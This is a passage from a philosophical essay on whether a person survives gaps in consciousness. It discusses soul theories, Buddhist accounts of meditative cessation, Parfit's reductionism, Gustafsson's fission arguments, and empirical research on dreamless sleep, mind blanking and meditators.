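Animalists also have to say what makes a life continue. Skrzypek (2024) argues that they face a dilemma. If a life's continuity consists only of facts about its parts and processes, animalism has two serious problems that its closest competitor avoids. That competitor is Thomas Aquinas's doctrine that a human being is an animal whose matter is organised by a soul. If continuity is something more, animalism is much like Aquinas's doctrine.

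The British philosophers John Foster and Richard Swinburne defended a more independent kind of soul. Foster argued in *The Immaterial Self* (1991) that the subject of experience is a simple, immaterial thing. Swinburne argued in *The Evolution of the Soul* (1986) that a person has a body and a soul but needs only the soul to exist.

A soul without parts can't be partly there, so the small steps in Labukt's operations pose no problem for this view. At each step the patient's soul either exists or doesn't, even if nobody can tell which. How quickly aliens replace her neurons doesn't matter in itself. If surgeons divided her brain between two bodies, at most one of the people who woke would have her soul.

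The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues for a similar view in *Against Materialism*. If he is a material thing, he reasons, he must be his body or some part of it, such as his brain. But it seems possible for him to go on existing while someone replaces all the parts of his body so rapidly that the original body is destroyed. If so, he is not identical with that body, and he makes a similar argument about the brain. The argument relies on his claim that people can sometimes tell what is possible just by thinking. McMahan, who holds that a fast replacement of the brain is fatal, would say that Plantinga has imagined a replica.

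Descartes held that the soul is always thinking, so it has no gaps in thought to survive. Swinburne holds that it can stop thinking and still exist. He compares the soul to a light bulb and the brain to a socket. The bulb shines only in a working socket with the current on, but it still exists when the current is off.

The comparison doesn't explain what a soul's existence consists of while it has no experiences, since an unlit bulb still has glass and a filament that anyone can inspect. Swinburne answers that a sleeper's soul exists because normal bodily processes will make it function again, or because people could make it do so with the techniques available to them. This gives the expected result for sleep, anaesthesia and deep cooling. But it makes the soul's existence depend on the state of the body and the hospital's equipment, which was also the problem with McMahan's word "irreversibly".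 If a soul simply exists or doesn't, it shouldn't matter whether the hospital has a machine to rewarm the patient's blood. Swinburne's defenders could treat his answer as a rule for when people may reasonably say that a soul exists. Whether it does exist would then not depend on the equipment, but nobody could check.

### Whether the same soul comes back

Madden considers souls mainly of historical interest, because it is hard to explain how something immaterial could affect the material world. The problem gets worse when brain activity stops. While the patient is awake, a soul might be hers because her brain causes its experiences and its decisions move her arms. While she is cold and her brain is inactive, neither affects the other, so their interaction can't explain why the soul is still hers.

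If surgeons cool two patients at the same time until both EEGs are flat, a defender of souls has to explain why each soul would return to its own brain. On the usual conception, souls have no location, so neither soul can have stayed near its brain. A defender could say that each soul is disposed to respond to only one brain, as a key fits only one lock even when it is in a drawer. But a key fits its lock because of its shape, and a soul without parts has no shape. Swinburne, a Christian, can add that God joins each soul to its brain, but that would settle which soul returns only for people who already believe in such a God.

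Even if something ties each soul to its brain, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the tie had held. Locke, who distinguished persons from souls, found no proof that one thinking substance never receives another's memories and mistakes the other's actions for its own. Immanuel Kant later compared souls to a row of elastic balls, in which each ball passes all its motion to the next. If souls passed on their states this way, the last would remember the whole series as its own life. The patient could have received a new soul while she was cold and would still wake feeling exactly as she does now.

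Swinburne replies that memory and a continuing brain are evidence that a person has the same soul, though they aren't what makes it the same, and that a single soul is the simplest explanation of this evidence. Astronomers reason similarly when they identify a comet from sightings decades apart. But they can also track comets for long stretches and calculate their orbits, and nobody has tracked a soul, even overnight. The animalist has an advantage here, because a nurse can watch the patient's body from the first injection until the patient wakes.

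Some people who believe in souls deny that a preserved body still contains one. Eberl (2008), in *Potentiality, Possibility, and the Irreversibility of Death*, follows Aristotle and Aquinas in holding that a soul can be present only in a body that has life potentially in it. Eberl concludes that a cryopreserved corpse does not meet this condition. If the corpse were revived, Eberl would say that the person's soul had separated from the body and later returned.

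The table applies these views to each depth of stopping.

| What has to last | Dreamless sleep | General anaesthesia | Flat EEG in deep cooling | Vitrified body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life, which may be suspended (van Inwagen) | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives if the cold stopped her particles while they were still engaged in a life |
| A life that is still going on (Hoffman and Rosenkrantz) | Survives | Survives | Survives if slowed metabolism is enough | Stops existing, and exists again if she revives |
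| A soul that the body could make function again (Swinburne) | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives if available techniques could wake her |
| A soul in a body with life potentially in it (Eberl) | Survives | Survives | Survives if her body still has that potential | Her soul leaves, and returns if she revives |

The views disagree clearly only about vitrification, and reviving a vitrified patient might not settle that disagreement. If a woman woke with all her memories, van Inwagen could say that her life had been suspended, Eberl that her soul had returned, and Hoffman and Rosenkrantz that she had stopped existing and then existed again. A biologist who examined her tissue before revival could tell van Inwagen whether her cells were alive when they were vitrified, but no examination could tell Eberl or Swinburne which soul the revived woman had.

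## The view that there is no lasting self to lose

Nobody can check which soul a revived woman has, possibly because she has none. Buddhist philosophers hold that a person is a series of events in which earlier ones cause later ones, with no lasting self beneath them. The British philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar view in the twentieth century. If they are right, surgeons who stop a patient's brain activity interrupt a series of events but can't destroy a lasting self, because the patient never had one. The Buddhists still had to explain how a mind that has stopped can start again, and Parfit still had to explain why the patient should care about whoever wakes.

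### A mind that stops for seven days

In the fifth century the Indian philosopher Vasubandhu wrote the *Treasury of Metaphysics*, a summary of Buddhist theory that reduces the world to momentary events. By one estimate, more than 65 moments pass while a strong man snaps his fingers. As Griffiths explains in *On Being Mindless* (1986), Vasubandhu thought that persons exist only in the way that tables and chairs do, as large collections of events that people find it useful to call by one name.

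Hume accepted that he didn't exist while he slept soundly. Buddhist philosophers also had to explain what makes a mind start again after it stops, because they held that every event has a cause and that the series of events making up a person ends only in nirvana, the final release from rebirth.

The hardest case for Buddhist philosophers was the attainment of cessation (*nirodha samāpatti*), a state of deep meditation in which, according to early Buddhist scriptures, no mental events occur. Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century Theravāda scholar, wrote that a monk enters it by passing through eight increasingly quiet states of concentration, reflecting after each that it is impermanent. After the last, his mind runs for another moment or two and then stops, typically for seven days, while his body stays alive. Vasubandhu thought that ordinary people could not enter cessation because they would take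 it for non-existence and be afraid.

The puzzle comes from three claims that many Buddhists accepted:

1. Every mental event needs a cause that comes immediately before it and is also mental.
2. No mental events occur during cessation.
3. The monk's mental life later resumes.

Bodily events can contribute to mental ones. Seeing red paint requires an eye and some paint, but also a preceding moment of mind. The first mental event on the seventh day has no mental event immediately before it, so by the first claim it should never happen. O'Leary, who reviewed Griffiths's book, considers this puzzle of minor interest in itself, but it matters for the cooled patient because the same reasoning implies that she will never wake.

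### What restarts the monk

According to the Theravāda, the monk's own intention wakes him, because he decides how long to stay in cessation before he enters it. Buddhaghosa adds that he will also come out if the Buddha summons him or his community needs him. He should check beforehand that he has at least seven days to live, since nobody can die during cessation and a monk whose time runs out has to emerge first. Griffiths objects that the intention has to take effect a week after it occurred, while Buddhists hold that things are short-lived and can act only while they exist. The summons is even harder to explain, because a monk with no mental events can't hear it.

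The Vaibhāṣikas, the school whose system Vasubandhu expounded, accepted that a cause can act across a gap. They held that past events still exist, although they no longer function as they did, so the monk's last moment of mind before cessation can cause his first moment afterwards. A few scholars added that the two moments are consecutive because nothing of the same kind separates them, just as two instalments of a serial are consecutive even if the magazine misses a month.

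A rival school, the Sautrāntikas, denied that the past exists. The Sautrāntika commentator Yaśomitra compared cause and effect to the two ends of a balance beam, where one end rises at the moment the other falls. Griffiths adds that the Vaibhāṣikas never explained why a past event should take effect on one day rather than another. Gustafsson's link between the last experience before sleep and the first one after it also spans a gap, but it requires the same brain before and after.

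The Sautrāntikas thought that the living body restarts the mind. Buddhists of all schools believed that some beings spend a period without bodies, in what they called the formless realms, and later have bodies again. If a body can arise from a mind, the Sautrāntikas argued, a mind can arise from a body. They said that mind and body "seed" each other, so that the monk's last thoughts plant seeds in his body, which ripen when cessation ends.

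Sthiramati, a Yogācāra commentator, objected that causes must resemble their effects, which is why human parents have human children and not elephants. If a body could produce a mind without any mental cause, nothing would determine which kind of experience came first, or prevent every kind from arising at once. He also asked what makes the seeds ripen when they do. Griffiths thinks the image of seeds hides a dilemma. If the seeds are mental, the monk's mind never completely stopped, and if they are physical, something physical restarted it.

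A modern neuroscientist would probably choose the second option. If a brain stores memory and character in its structure, that structure can play the role of the seeds and explain why the patient wakes with her own memories. The surgeons' rewarming explains why she wakes when she does. This answers both of Sthiramati's objections, but it requires giving up the rule that a mental event needs a mental cause, which none of the schools would do, as Griffiths had pointed out in *On being mindless* (1983), an article that preceded the book. The monk's body may also retain more brain activity from which consciousness could resume than the patient's does, since Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, scanned three meditators in a state modelled on cessation and found no general suppression of brain activity.

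### A mind that never quite stops

The remaining answer was to deny that the monk's mind stops. The scholar Vasumitra proposed that a faint, "unmanifest" consciousness continues throughout cessation. His opponent Ghoṣaka replied that consciousness always has an object, and that whenever a sense, its object and consciousness come together, there is contact, which produces sensation. Cessation would therefore contain the sensations it is supposed to end.

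Vasumitra answered that a cause need not always produce its usual effect. Buddhists say that sensation causes desire, yet an enlightened person has sensations without desires. Ghoṣaka replied that, according to the scriptures, sensation causes desire only when it arises from contact combined with ignorance, which the enlightened have overcome. The scriptures place no such condition on contact causing sensation. Griffiths thinks Vasumitra had no effective reply, because he shared Ghoṣaka's assumption that consciousness must have an object.

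The Yogācāra philosophers gave up that assumption. They proposed a storehouse consciousness (*ālayavijñāna*), which runs beneath ordinary experience and holds the seeds from which that experience grows. Sthiramati quotes a comparison with a flood, on which one wave or many may rise while the water flows on. During cessation there are no waves, but the flood continues and can produce new ones. The storehouse consciousness also explains why the monk isn't dead. The Buddha had said that consciousness does not leave the body of someone in cessation, and the Yogācāra philosophers argued that this could only be the storehouse consciousness.

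The name "storehouse consciousness" is misleading, since nobody experiences anything with it. It is more like Dainton's lasting capacity for consciousness than a stream of experience, although Dainton's capacity belongs to a physical system and the Yogācāra philosophers thought that everything is mental. Critics, some of them Buddhists, accused the school of bringing back the permanent self that Buddhism rejects. The school replied that the storehouse is only a series of momentary seeds, each producing the next. Griffiths suspects that this reply is special pleading, which seems fair. The storehouse consciousness does nearly everything a self would do, and its defenders introduced it largely because a bare series of events could not do those things. They also gave no way to detect it before someone failed to wake, because until then a monk with a storehouse consciousness would look the same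 as one without.

The Theravāda had a similar idea, the life continuum (*bhavaṅga*). It is a passive kind of mind that continues when a person is perceiving and thinking nothing, and it links a sleeper's last thought at night to her first in the morning. They also used it to connect a dying person with the newborn child who continues the same series. Thompson's *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness* lists the life continuum and the storehouse consciousness among Indian accounts of what continues in dreamless sleep. The Advaita Vedānta and Nyāya schools of Hindu philosophy also disagreed about this state.

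The life continuum would also have explained the monk's return, but the Theravādins did not use it for that. Buddhaghosa's commentator Dhammapāla implied that it is absent during cessation, which is why a monk has to come out of cessation in order to die. Their theory therefore explains how a sleeper's series continues through the night but not how the monk's continues through a week of cessation. Griffiths finds it unclear why they didn't take the obvious step of using the life continuum for both.

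### Parfit's club

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared persons to nations. A nation exists because people live together in certain ways on a certain territory, and nobody thinks it is an extra thing alongside them. Similarly, a person's existence consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected thoughts, experiences and actions. Parfit called this view reductionism and believed that the Buddha would have agreed with it.

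Parfit's example of a club is closer to the patient's situation. A club meets for several years and then stops. Years later, some of its members start meeting again under the same name and rules. Someone might ask whether they have revived the old club or founded a new one exactly like it. If the old rules don't settle this, there is nothing left to find out. Anyone who knows who met, when and under what rules knows all the facts, even if she can't say whether it is the same club. He called such a question empty, meaning that its possible answers describe the same facts in different words.

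Reid, who refused to treat persons like regiments, would have rejected Parfit's comparison of persons with clubs. Parfit agreed that most people side with Reid, and he thought Reid could have been right, because there might have been good evidence for souls. For example, a Japanese woman might seem to remember life as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age and tell archaeologists where she had buried a bracelet, and they might dig there and find it. Many such cases would give people reason to think that something passes from one life to another. Parfit thought there was no good evidence of this kind. Swinburne would say that people can have reason to believe in souls without reports of past lives, so the comparison is more a statement of Parfit's view than an argument for it.

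Gustafsson describes one of his arguments, which uses a range of possible operations. At one end the surgeons leave you untouched, and at the other they replace all of you with parts from someone else. Each operation in between replaces slightly more of you than the last. Your reason to care about the person who wakes seems to weaken gradually along the range, but identity can't be a matter of degree, because a person either is you or isn't. Identity therefore can't be what gives you that reason.

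### One brain, two people

Parfit's best-known argument is about fission, the division of one person into two. In his version, your body is fatally injured, and so are the brains of your two brothers. Surgeons divide your brain and put half in each brother's body. Both people who wake up have your character, seem to remember your life and believe that they are you.

Parfit thought that you would have survived if only one half of your brain had survived the transplant. It would be strange if you died because the other half survived too. He asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Like Williams in the case of Charles and Robert, Parfit concluded that neither person is you, but he thought that this is nothing like ordinary death. Your relation to each of them contains everything that your relation to a single survivor would have, and the only reason it isn't identity is that there are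 two of them.

Parfit thought that psychological continuity is what matters, and that it could have any cause. It required enough memories, intentions and other mental features to carry over from each day to the next, and he set the threshold at half the number that carry over in an ordinary life. He didn't see how something as external as the existence of a second successor could matter so much.

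The cooled patient has only one successor, who has her brain and nearly all of her memories. Parfit could tell her that the woman who wakes will be her, but she would learn nothing from this that her surgeons had not already explained. If her brain were vitrified and technicians rebuilt a third of its connections by guesswork, he might say there was no answer to whether the woman who woke was her. In both cases she would do better to ask what can go wrong, and how much of her memory and character the operation will preserve.

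This view makes the operation less frightening because it holds that survival never involves a deep fact that the patient could lose, even when she dozes off on the sofa. Parfit found this liberating. He had once seen his life as a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and when he changed his mind the walls disappeared. But he also thought that one could defend what he called the Extreme Claim, that nobody has reason for special concern about their own future. A patient who accepted this claim would have no self-interested reason to fear the operation or to hope that it succeeds.

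### Whose pain it will be

Suppose the surgeons warn the patient that whoever wakes will be in severe pain for a day, and she wants to know whether she will feel it. Telling her that the question is empty doesn't seem to help, because somebody will feel the pain and it seems that she either will or won't be that person. Pain can't be half hers in the way that half of a club may survive. Bernard Williams made this point in 1970, when he argued that nobody can form an expectation that matches a future in which it is indeterminate whether they will be the one who suffers.

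Parfit thought that people demand a yes or no because they believe in a further fact, and that they should give up both the demand and the belief. He admitted that he could accept this on reflection but would probably never completely lose the intuition against it. That intuition counts against his view, but it also counts against rival views, since Dainton's capacities have borderline cases and so does the life of an animal. Only a simple soul would guarantee that the patient's question has a yes or no answer, and even then nobody could tell her which it is.

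### Lefty, Righty and the sleeping pill

Gustafsson accepts that identity isn't what matters but denies that psychological continuity is what matters instead. He begins by changing Reid's story so that the old general remembers the flogging but has forgotten being an officer. Parfit's more everyday case is a sleeping pill that leaves a person awake for an hour but erases her memory of the second half-hour.

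If psychological continuity consists of memories and has to run forwards in time, someone in that second half-hour has no reason for special concern about the person who wakes the next morning. Learning that she had taken such a pill should then trouble her as much as learning that she had taken a fatal poison, which Gustafsson thinks is absurd. The sedated patient talking to her anaesthetist would be in the same position.

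The obvious repair is to let the links run backwards as well as forwards. The officer can then reach the general through the boy, whom both remember. But Gustafsson shows that this repair fails when a person divides. He calls the person before the division Wholly and the two afterwards Lefty and Righty. The chains have the same shape:

$$\text{Officer} \to \text{Boy} \to \text{General}$$

$$\text{Lefty} \to \text{Wholly} \to \text{Old Righty}$$

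If the first chain gives the officer reason for special concern about the general, the second gives Lefty reason for special concern about Righty in old age. Lefty should then dread Righty's pain at the dentist as if it were his own, even if they live in different countries and never speak.

Gustafsson considers several ways out:

- A defender could accept only links with the right kind of cause. But Wholly has reason to care about both Lefty and Righty, so the links on both sides of Wholly must be of the right kind, and together they still join Lefty to Righty.
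- A rule against branching would exclude Lefty, but it has no justification here. Identity can hold only between one thing and itself, while concern can extend to two people, as Wholly's does.
- A defender could keep the forward direction and count lasting beliefs and desires as well as memories. This deals with the sleeping pill. But if Lefty publishes a philosophy paper that converts Righty to many of his most basic beliefs, those beliefs now depend on Lefty's, and enough influence of this kind would give Lefty reason to care about Righty as he cares about himself.

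Gustafsson thinks the account can exclude such cases only by requiring that the links depend on the continued existence of a brain. The account would then no longer be purely psychological.

The argument relies on the judgment that Lefty has no special reason to care about Righty. Parfit gave up part of that judgment. He thought that if one of the two were to die soon, that person could regard the other's long life much as he would regard his own, but not if both were going to live for years. Gustafsson finds the distinction arbitrary, and Parfit conceded that the view is hard to believe. Someone could still accept the whole conclusion, including that Lefty has special reason to worry about Righty's teeth, though that seems a lot to accept in order to keep the brain out of the theory.

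If what matters requires continuity through the same brain, the patient who wakes from deep cooling has it and a duplicate made from a recording does not. Gustafsson points out that anyone who adds this requirement must explain why continuity through a brain justifies special concern when the same continuity by another route doesn't. He thinks the continuity of experience itself is what matters. On that view, the patient has reason to care about the woman who wakes only if her stream of consciousness can span the time when her brain was cold.

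## Whether experience stops in dreamless sleep and similar states

Gustafsson's stream of consciousness has to span a gap only if experience stops, and most people assume it stops every night. Thompson quotes the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who describes consciousness as what "vanishes every night when we fall into a dreamless sleep". If some faint experience continues all night, sleep doesn't break the stream, and the bridge problem doesn't arise for sleepers.

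It would be hard to show that experience continues without a break through a night's sleep. Even one second without it breaks the stream of experience, so evidence that sleepers experience more than they remember doesn't show this.

### "I slept well"

Two schools of Indian philosophy, Advaita Vedānta and Nyāya, argued for centuries about whether experience stops in dreamless sleep. Both accepted that a person who wakes from dreamless sleep can correctly say, "I slept peacefully and I did not know anything," but they disagreed about how the person knows this.

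The Advaitins thought that a person who wakes from deep sleep remembers having slept peacefully and known nothing, rather than inferring it from how rested she feels. Since people can remember only what they have experienced, they argued, she must have experienced both the peace and her own not knowing while she slept. Thompson finds the earliest version of this argument in a third- or fourth-century commentary on the *Yoga Sūtras*. On that account, people perceive things when awake and images when dreaming, while in deep sleep they are conscious without being conscious of any object.

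The Nyāya philosophers thought that a sleeper who wakes and says she knew nothing has inferred it. Thompson reconstructs the inference roughly as follows. While she slept, her senses and mental faculties had shut down. Whenever that happens, as in a faint or after a blow to the head, a person knows nothing. So she knew nothing. Nobody goes through these steps on waking, but they justify what she says, just as smoke on a hill justifies the belief that there is a fire.

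The Advaitins asked how someone who wakes from dreamless sleep knows that her faculties had shut down. If she infers it from having known nothing at the time, she is arguing in a circle. If she infers it from her senses feeling refreshed, she must already have learned that refreshed senses have been inactive, but she can never have observed her own senses being inactive. If she relies on a further inference, the same question arises.

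This is a good reply if the woman has only her own mind to go on. But she can also look at the clock, and she has watched other people sleep, so she doesn't need to remember sleeping to know that she slept. She can't learn in this way that she experienced nothing, though, because nobody can see whether a sleeper is having experiences. To conclude that, she needs a general rule that people in her condition have no experiences, and the evidence for the rule would have to include what sleepers say when they wake up. Her reasoning is therefore still circular, as the Advaitins claim, though the circle includes other people's reports as well as her own.

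Their own explanation has a weakness too, because "I did not know anything" may only describe what she finds when she searches her memory now. A man who can't recall a particular lunch from last year isn't remembering an experience of eating nothing. People can also be wrong about how they slept. Thompson mentions that when researchers wake insomnia patients during recorded sleep, the patients often say they were already awake. He replies that the argument needs only the possibility that some memories of dreamless sleep are accurate. This is enough for his modest conclusion that experience may occur in some dreamless sleep. He accepts that a sleeper could also have periods with no experience and remember only the conscious parts, merged together.

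Each school had reasons outside the argument for its answer. The Nyāya philosophers believed in an immaterial self that is conscious only when its faculties are working, so, like Swinburne's soul, it can exist without experience. The Advaitins believed that the self is pure consciousness, so it would end if consciousness did. Their view is close to Descartes's, except that he held that a sleeper is always thinking, while they held that a dreamless sleeper is conscious without thinking about anything.

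In her commentary *Just in Time* (2015), the philosopher Jennifer Windt notes that a sleeper who reports "nothing" might mean either that she had an experience in which nothing appeared or that she had no experience. Someone sitting in a dark room sees that it is dark, whereas her elbow doesn't see anything. Windt suggests that the simplest experience in sleep might be only a sense of the present moment and of time passing, without objects, feelings or a sense of being someone. In that case, a sleeper could have an experience all night and have almost nothing to describe.

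### Waking people up to ask them

Since the 1930s, researchers have woken sleepers to ask about their experiences. In *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013) studied seven people over 44 nights. A computerised sound woke the sleepers every 15 to 30 minutes, and they described the last thing they had experienced before it. The researchers separately counted "white dreams", in which someone was sure of having experienced something but couldn't say what.

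The answers depend partly on the stage of sleep. In REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, the EEG looks much as it does when people are awake. The other stages run from N1, when people are falling asleep, through N2, which takes up about half the night, to N3, when large slow waves dominate the EEG. The proportions below come from *Multisensory integration in peripersonal space indexes consciousness states in sleep*.

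| Stage before waking | Experience with content | Experience, content forgotten | No experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 87.9% | 12.1% | 0% |
| N2 | 56.2% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| N3 | 32.1% | 17.9% | 50% |

Even in the deepest sleep, half the awakenings produced some report of experience, but other studies give different figures. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* puts reports of unconsciousness at 58% for N2 and 77% for N3. Stucky (2025), in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, reviewed 69 studies and found that people reported no experience about equally often after N2 and N3.

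Changes in method account for some of the variation. A large early study found dreams after only 7% of awakenings from non-REM sleep, and by the 1990s the average was about 60%. Human sleep is unlikely to have changed that much in a few decades, but researchers had begun asking "What was going through your mind?" instead of "What were you dreaming?" Stucky also found that people recalled less when an alarm woke them than when someone called their name, and less in a laboratory than at home. So at least some of the sleepers who reported nothing must have had experiences they would have reported if they had been asked differently or woken more gently.

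Anyone who uses these figures to say when experience occurs must assume that sleepers can report its absence as reliably as its presence. Windt argues that dream researchers have always relied on this assumption, and that they can't trust reports of dreaming but distrust reports of not dreaming unless they have a separate reason. She adds that they should extend the same trust to reports of experience without content. These researchers would therefore be inconsistent if they ruled out experience in dreamless sleep by definition.

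### Three reasons for reporting nothing

Like a patient after an operation, a sleeper who wakes and reports nothing may have had no experience or may have forgotten one. She may also have had an experience that she can't describe.

Better questions can reveal experiences that people lacked words for. In *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* (2026), Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues recorded 44 healthy adults for four nights each and woke them 1,024 times from N2 sleep. People described an experience after 432 awakenings, reported a white dream after 364 and reported no experience after 228. After those 228 awakenings, the researchers asked whether they had been completely unconscious or had had a bare sense of being present or of time passing. On average, each person chose unconsciousness about half the time.

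Asking one further question halved the number of apparent gaps. People reported complete unconsciousness after only about one awakening in nine. The bare sense of presence that people reported is very similar to the minimal experience Windt had described eleven years earlier.

Some of these answers may be guesses by people who remembered nothing but had to pick one of two descriptions. But people didn't seem to be guessing at random, because the two answers went with different ratings of how deeply they had slept and how sleepy they felt on waking, each on a five-point scale. Sleep felt shallowest after a bare sense of presence, and an estimated 0.55 to 0.59 points deeper after dreams, white dreams or unconsciousness. People felt sleepiest after unconsciousness. Even so, someone whose sleep felt light might infer that they must have been faintly aware, much as the Nyāya philosophers would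 expect.

Michalak and colleagues also found that as the night went on, sleep felt deeper and dreams became more immersive, even though the slow waves of the EEG were weakening. A feeling of having slept deeply is therefore poor evidence that experience had stopped, since vivid dreams produce it too. The results also don't fit very well with the Advaitins' view that consciousness without an object is peaceful and belongs to the deepest sleep, because the people in this study who reported something like it felt that they had slept lightly. However, the study covered only N2, and reports from N3 might differ.

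The researchers did not solve the problem of forgetting. After more than a third of the awakenings, people were sure they had experienced something but had forgotten its content within moments. If people forget content that easily, some of them have probably also forgotten having an experience at all.

Behaviour doesn't settle whether a sleeper is experiencing anything. People with non-REM parasomnias, such as sleepwalking, may open their eyes, look surprised and explore their surroundings without fully waking. In *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, patients reported no experience after 19% of such episodes. Either people can look startled without experiencing anything, or these patients were startled and forgot it almost at once.

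A signal sent during sleep would avoid the problem of memory. Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025) note in *A dream EEG and mentation database* that people who know they are dreaming can signal without waking, for example by moving their eyes. Such a signal can prove that the sleeper is having an experience, but its absence doesn't prove that experience has stopped. A sleeper with only a sense of the present moment probably wouldn't remember agreeing to move her eyes.

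### Signs in the sleeping brain

Brain recordings might show whether someone asleep is having an experience without relying on their memory of it. Wong and colleagues combined 20 datasets, covering 505 people and 2,643 awakenings, and showed that the EEG before waking can predict whether people woken from REM or non-REM sleep will report an experience. Earlier studies found that sleepers who go on to report dreams tend to have weaker slow waves, and some also found more fast activity. But Stucky describes an experiment in which one team collected the recordings and a second team, trying to tell from them who had been dreaming, did no better than chance.

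Even if the recordings perfectly predicted who would later report an experience, they might reflect how well the brain stored memories rather than whether the person had an experience. Windt points out that researchers can't use reports to identify the signs of dreaming and then use those signs as independent proof that the reports are true.

Thompson also describes experiments that tested how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse. When people were awake, a pulse to one area set off activity that travelled to distant areas and lasted about 300 milliseconds. In deep sleep, the first response was stronger, but it stayed near the stimulated area and lasted about 150 milliseconds. Many neuroscientists conclude that the regions of the sleeping brain can no longer influence one another enough to produce experience. Thompson objects that widespread communication may be necessary only for experience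 that people can attend to, hold in mind and report, and that a fainter kind might not need it.

Comparing deep sleep with waking also mixes up differences in experience with everything else that changes when people fall asleep. *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness* avoids this by comparing people who reported dreams with people who reported nothing in the same kind of sleep. Researchers applied pulses to six people during non-REM sleep over 29 nights, then woke them and asked what had been going through their minds. They also asked anyone who reported nothing, or only a white dream, whether they were sure. This makes careless answers less likely, but the comparison still depends on the sleepers' memories.

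The circularity may be less serious than Windt suggests. People first judged thermometers by their own sense of hot and cold, and later learned to trust thermometers over their hands. Scientists could come to trust a brain measure in a similar way if it agreed with reports where these are most reliable, which is when people are awake or have just had a vivid dream. They could then apply it to sleepers who report nothing. It would be least trustworthy for detecting a bare sense of presence, because there are few reliable reports to check it against.

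### Blank minds in people who are awake

In mind blanking, people who are awake report that nothing was in their minds. It is a useful comparison with sleep because researchers can ask about it without waking anyone. In *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking*, Munoz-Musat, Le Coz and colleagues (2025) gave 62 healthy adults a dull task. Digits or faces appeared about once a second, and they had to press a button for each one unless it was a 3 or a smiling face. Every 40 to 70 seconds, the researchers interrupted them to ask about their state of mind just before the interruption. On average, people said they had been focused on the task 52% of the time, thinking about something else 35% and blank 16%.

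That last figure includes answers of "don't remember", which the researchers merged with mind blanking. The distinction matters for whether experience has gaps, but "don't remember" made up only 2.6% of all answers, so most of the answers counted as blank weren't reports of forgetting.

During blank moments, people responded more slowly and missed more of the pictures than when they were focused or thinking about something else. EEG activity slowed over the back of the head and sped up towards the front. Signals from distant parts of the brain became more synchronised but shared less information, much as a crowd clapping in unison conveys less than a crowd talking.

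When people were focused, the EEG also showed a strong response about 400 to 650 milliseconds after each picture. Some neuroscientists think this response shows that a stimulus has become conscious, and others think it reflects preparing to report the stimulus. The response was weaker when people's minds wandered, and there was no clear sign of it when their minds were blank. A computer program could detect from the EEG whether someone had just seen a face or a digit, except when the person's mind was blank.

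Munoz-Musat and colleagues conclude that blank moments are genuine gaps in the contents of consciousness. They acknowledge that people might instead have failed to notice their thoughts, store them in memory or find words for them. Forgetting is less of a problem here than in sleep, since people answered immediately and didn't have to wake up first. But the picture results show only that the brain was processing the outside world poorly, which could happen because someone was absorbed in a vague feeling she couldn't name. People also weren't entirely cut off from the pictures, since even in blank moments they missed fewer than 20% of those that required a response.

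A mind without contents can also have experience. People in these studies often describe a feeling of emptiness, which suggests that they experienced absence, a state Windt distinguished from having no experience. The study's results don't show which state people were in, because its question about being blank covered both.

If blank moments are gaps in experience, then gaps are common in waking life, at least during boring tasks. This would fit Strawson's view that his own consciousness keeps restarting during the day. It would be a problem for anyone who thinks that a gap ends a mind but hopes that this happens only in sleep and surgery, because a driver's mind would also end if it went blank for a few seconds on the motorway.

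### Three meditators in a scanner

Yang and colleagues studied people who say that they can stop their experience deliberately. They call this state extended cessation. It is their counterpart to the attainment that puzzled Vasubandhu, though they don't claim that the two are the same. The participants were three men aged 32, 46 and 66, who estimated that they had meditated for at least 15,000, 9,000 and 35,000 hours. Each spent three 15-minute runs in a 7-tesla scanner, which is powerful enough to show small structures deep in the brain. They pressed a button when they began to enter the state and again when they came out. The researchers discarded the minute after the first press and the minute before the second, then compared the rest with periods in which the same men silently recounted their past week or counted down from 10,000 in fives.

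The scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen in cubes of brain 1.1 millimetres across. The main measure was regional homogeneity, which is how closely the signal in each cube rises and falls in time with the signals in neighbouring cubes. It indicates little about how active those cubes are.

All three men reported that they typically have no experience during cessation. Compared with the control tasks, regional homogeneity was higher in parts of the visual cortex and other areas at the back of the brain, and in brainstem regions that regulate the body. It was lower in several areas involved in emotion, bodily feeling, evaluation and memory. Yang and colleagues conclude that experience can stop without brain activity being suppressed overall. If they are right, the meditators lost all experience while losing far less brain activity than a patient in deep cooling does, so the amount of brain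 activity lost is a poor guide to whether experience has stopped.

The evidence for this is limited. Yang and colleagues warn that regional homogeneity doesn't measure how active a region is. They also standardised the values, and if they did this within each scan, as researchers commonly do, an equal fall throughout the brain would not have shown up. The comparison does show that parts of the brain changed in different ways, which is some evidence against a uniform shutdown. But in the 66-year-old, who entered the state by a different method, many of the deeper and more integrative regions changed in the opposite direction, so the group pattern may not hold for other meditators.

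It is also uncertain whether experience stopped at all. The men filled in a questionnaire about how they usually experience cessation, two of them after data collection had ended. Their expertise only partly protects against mistaken reports. Windt cites a study in which meditators were more confident than other people that they could detect their own heartbeats, but were no better at it.

Forgetting remains a serious possibility. One of the regions with lower homogeneity was the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories of events. The same change might appear whether the brain had stopped having experiences or had only stopped recording them. The men also said that when they emerged, they were vividly aware, but not of any object. Yang and colleagues take this to be experience returning, while an Advaitin would take it to be a trace of awareness that had never stopped.

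The researchers accept that they can't yet rule out that the meditators are in a similar state, such as deep absorption, in which some experience continues. They don't plan to test whether the meditators have experiences and then forget them, but they could do so by interrupting them at random moments and immediately asking the question that Michalak and colleagues put to their sleepers. If the men consistently chose complete unconsciousness over a bare sense of presence, the case for a real gap in experience would be stronger. Magnetic pulses during the state would add evidence that doesn't depend on memory. If the brain's response to the pulses spread widely, as it does in waking brains, that would suggest either that the meditators were still having experiences or that a spreading response isn't a reliable sign of experience.

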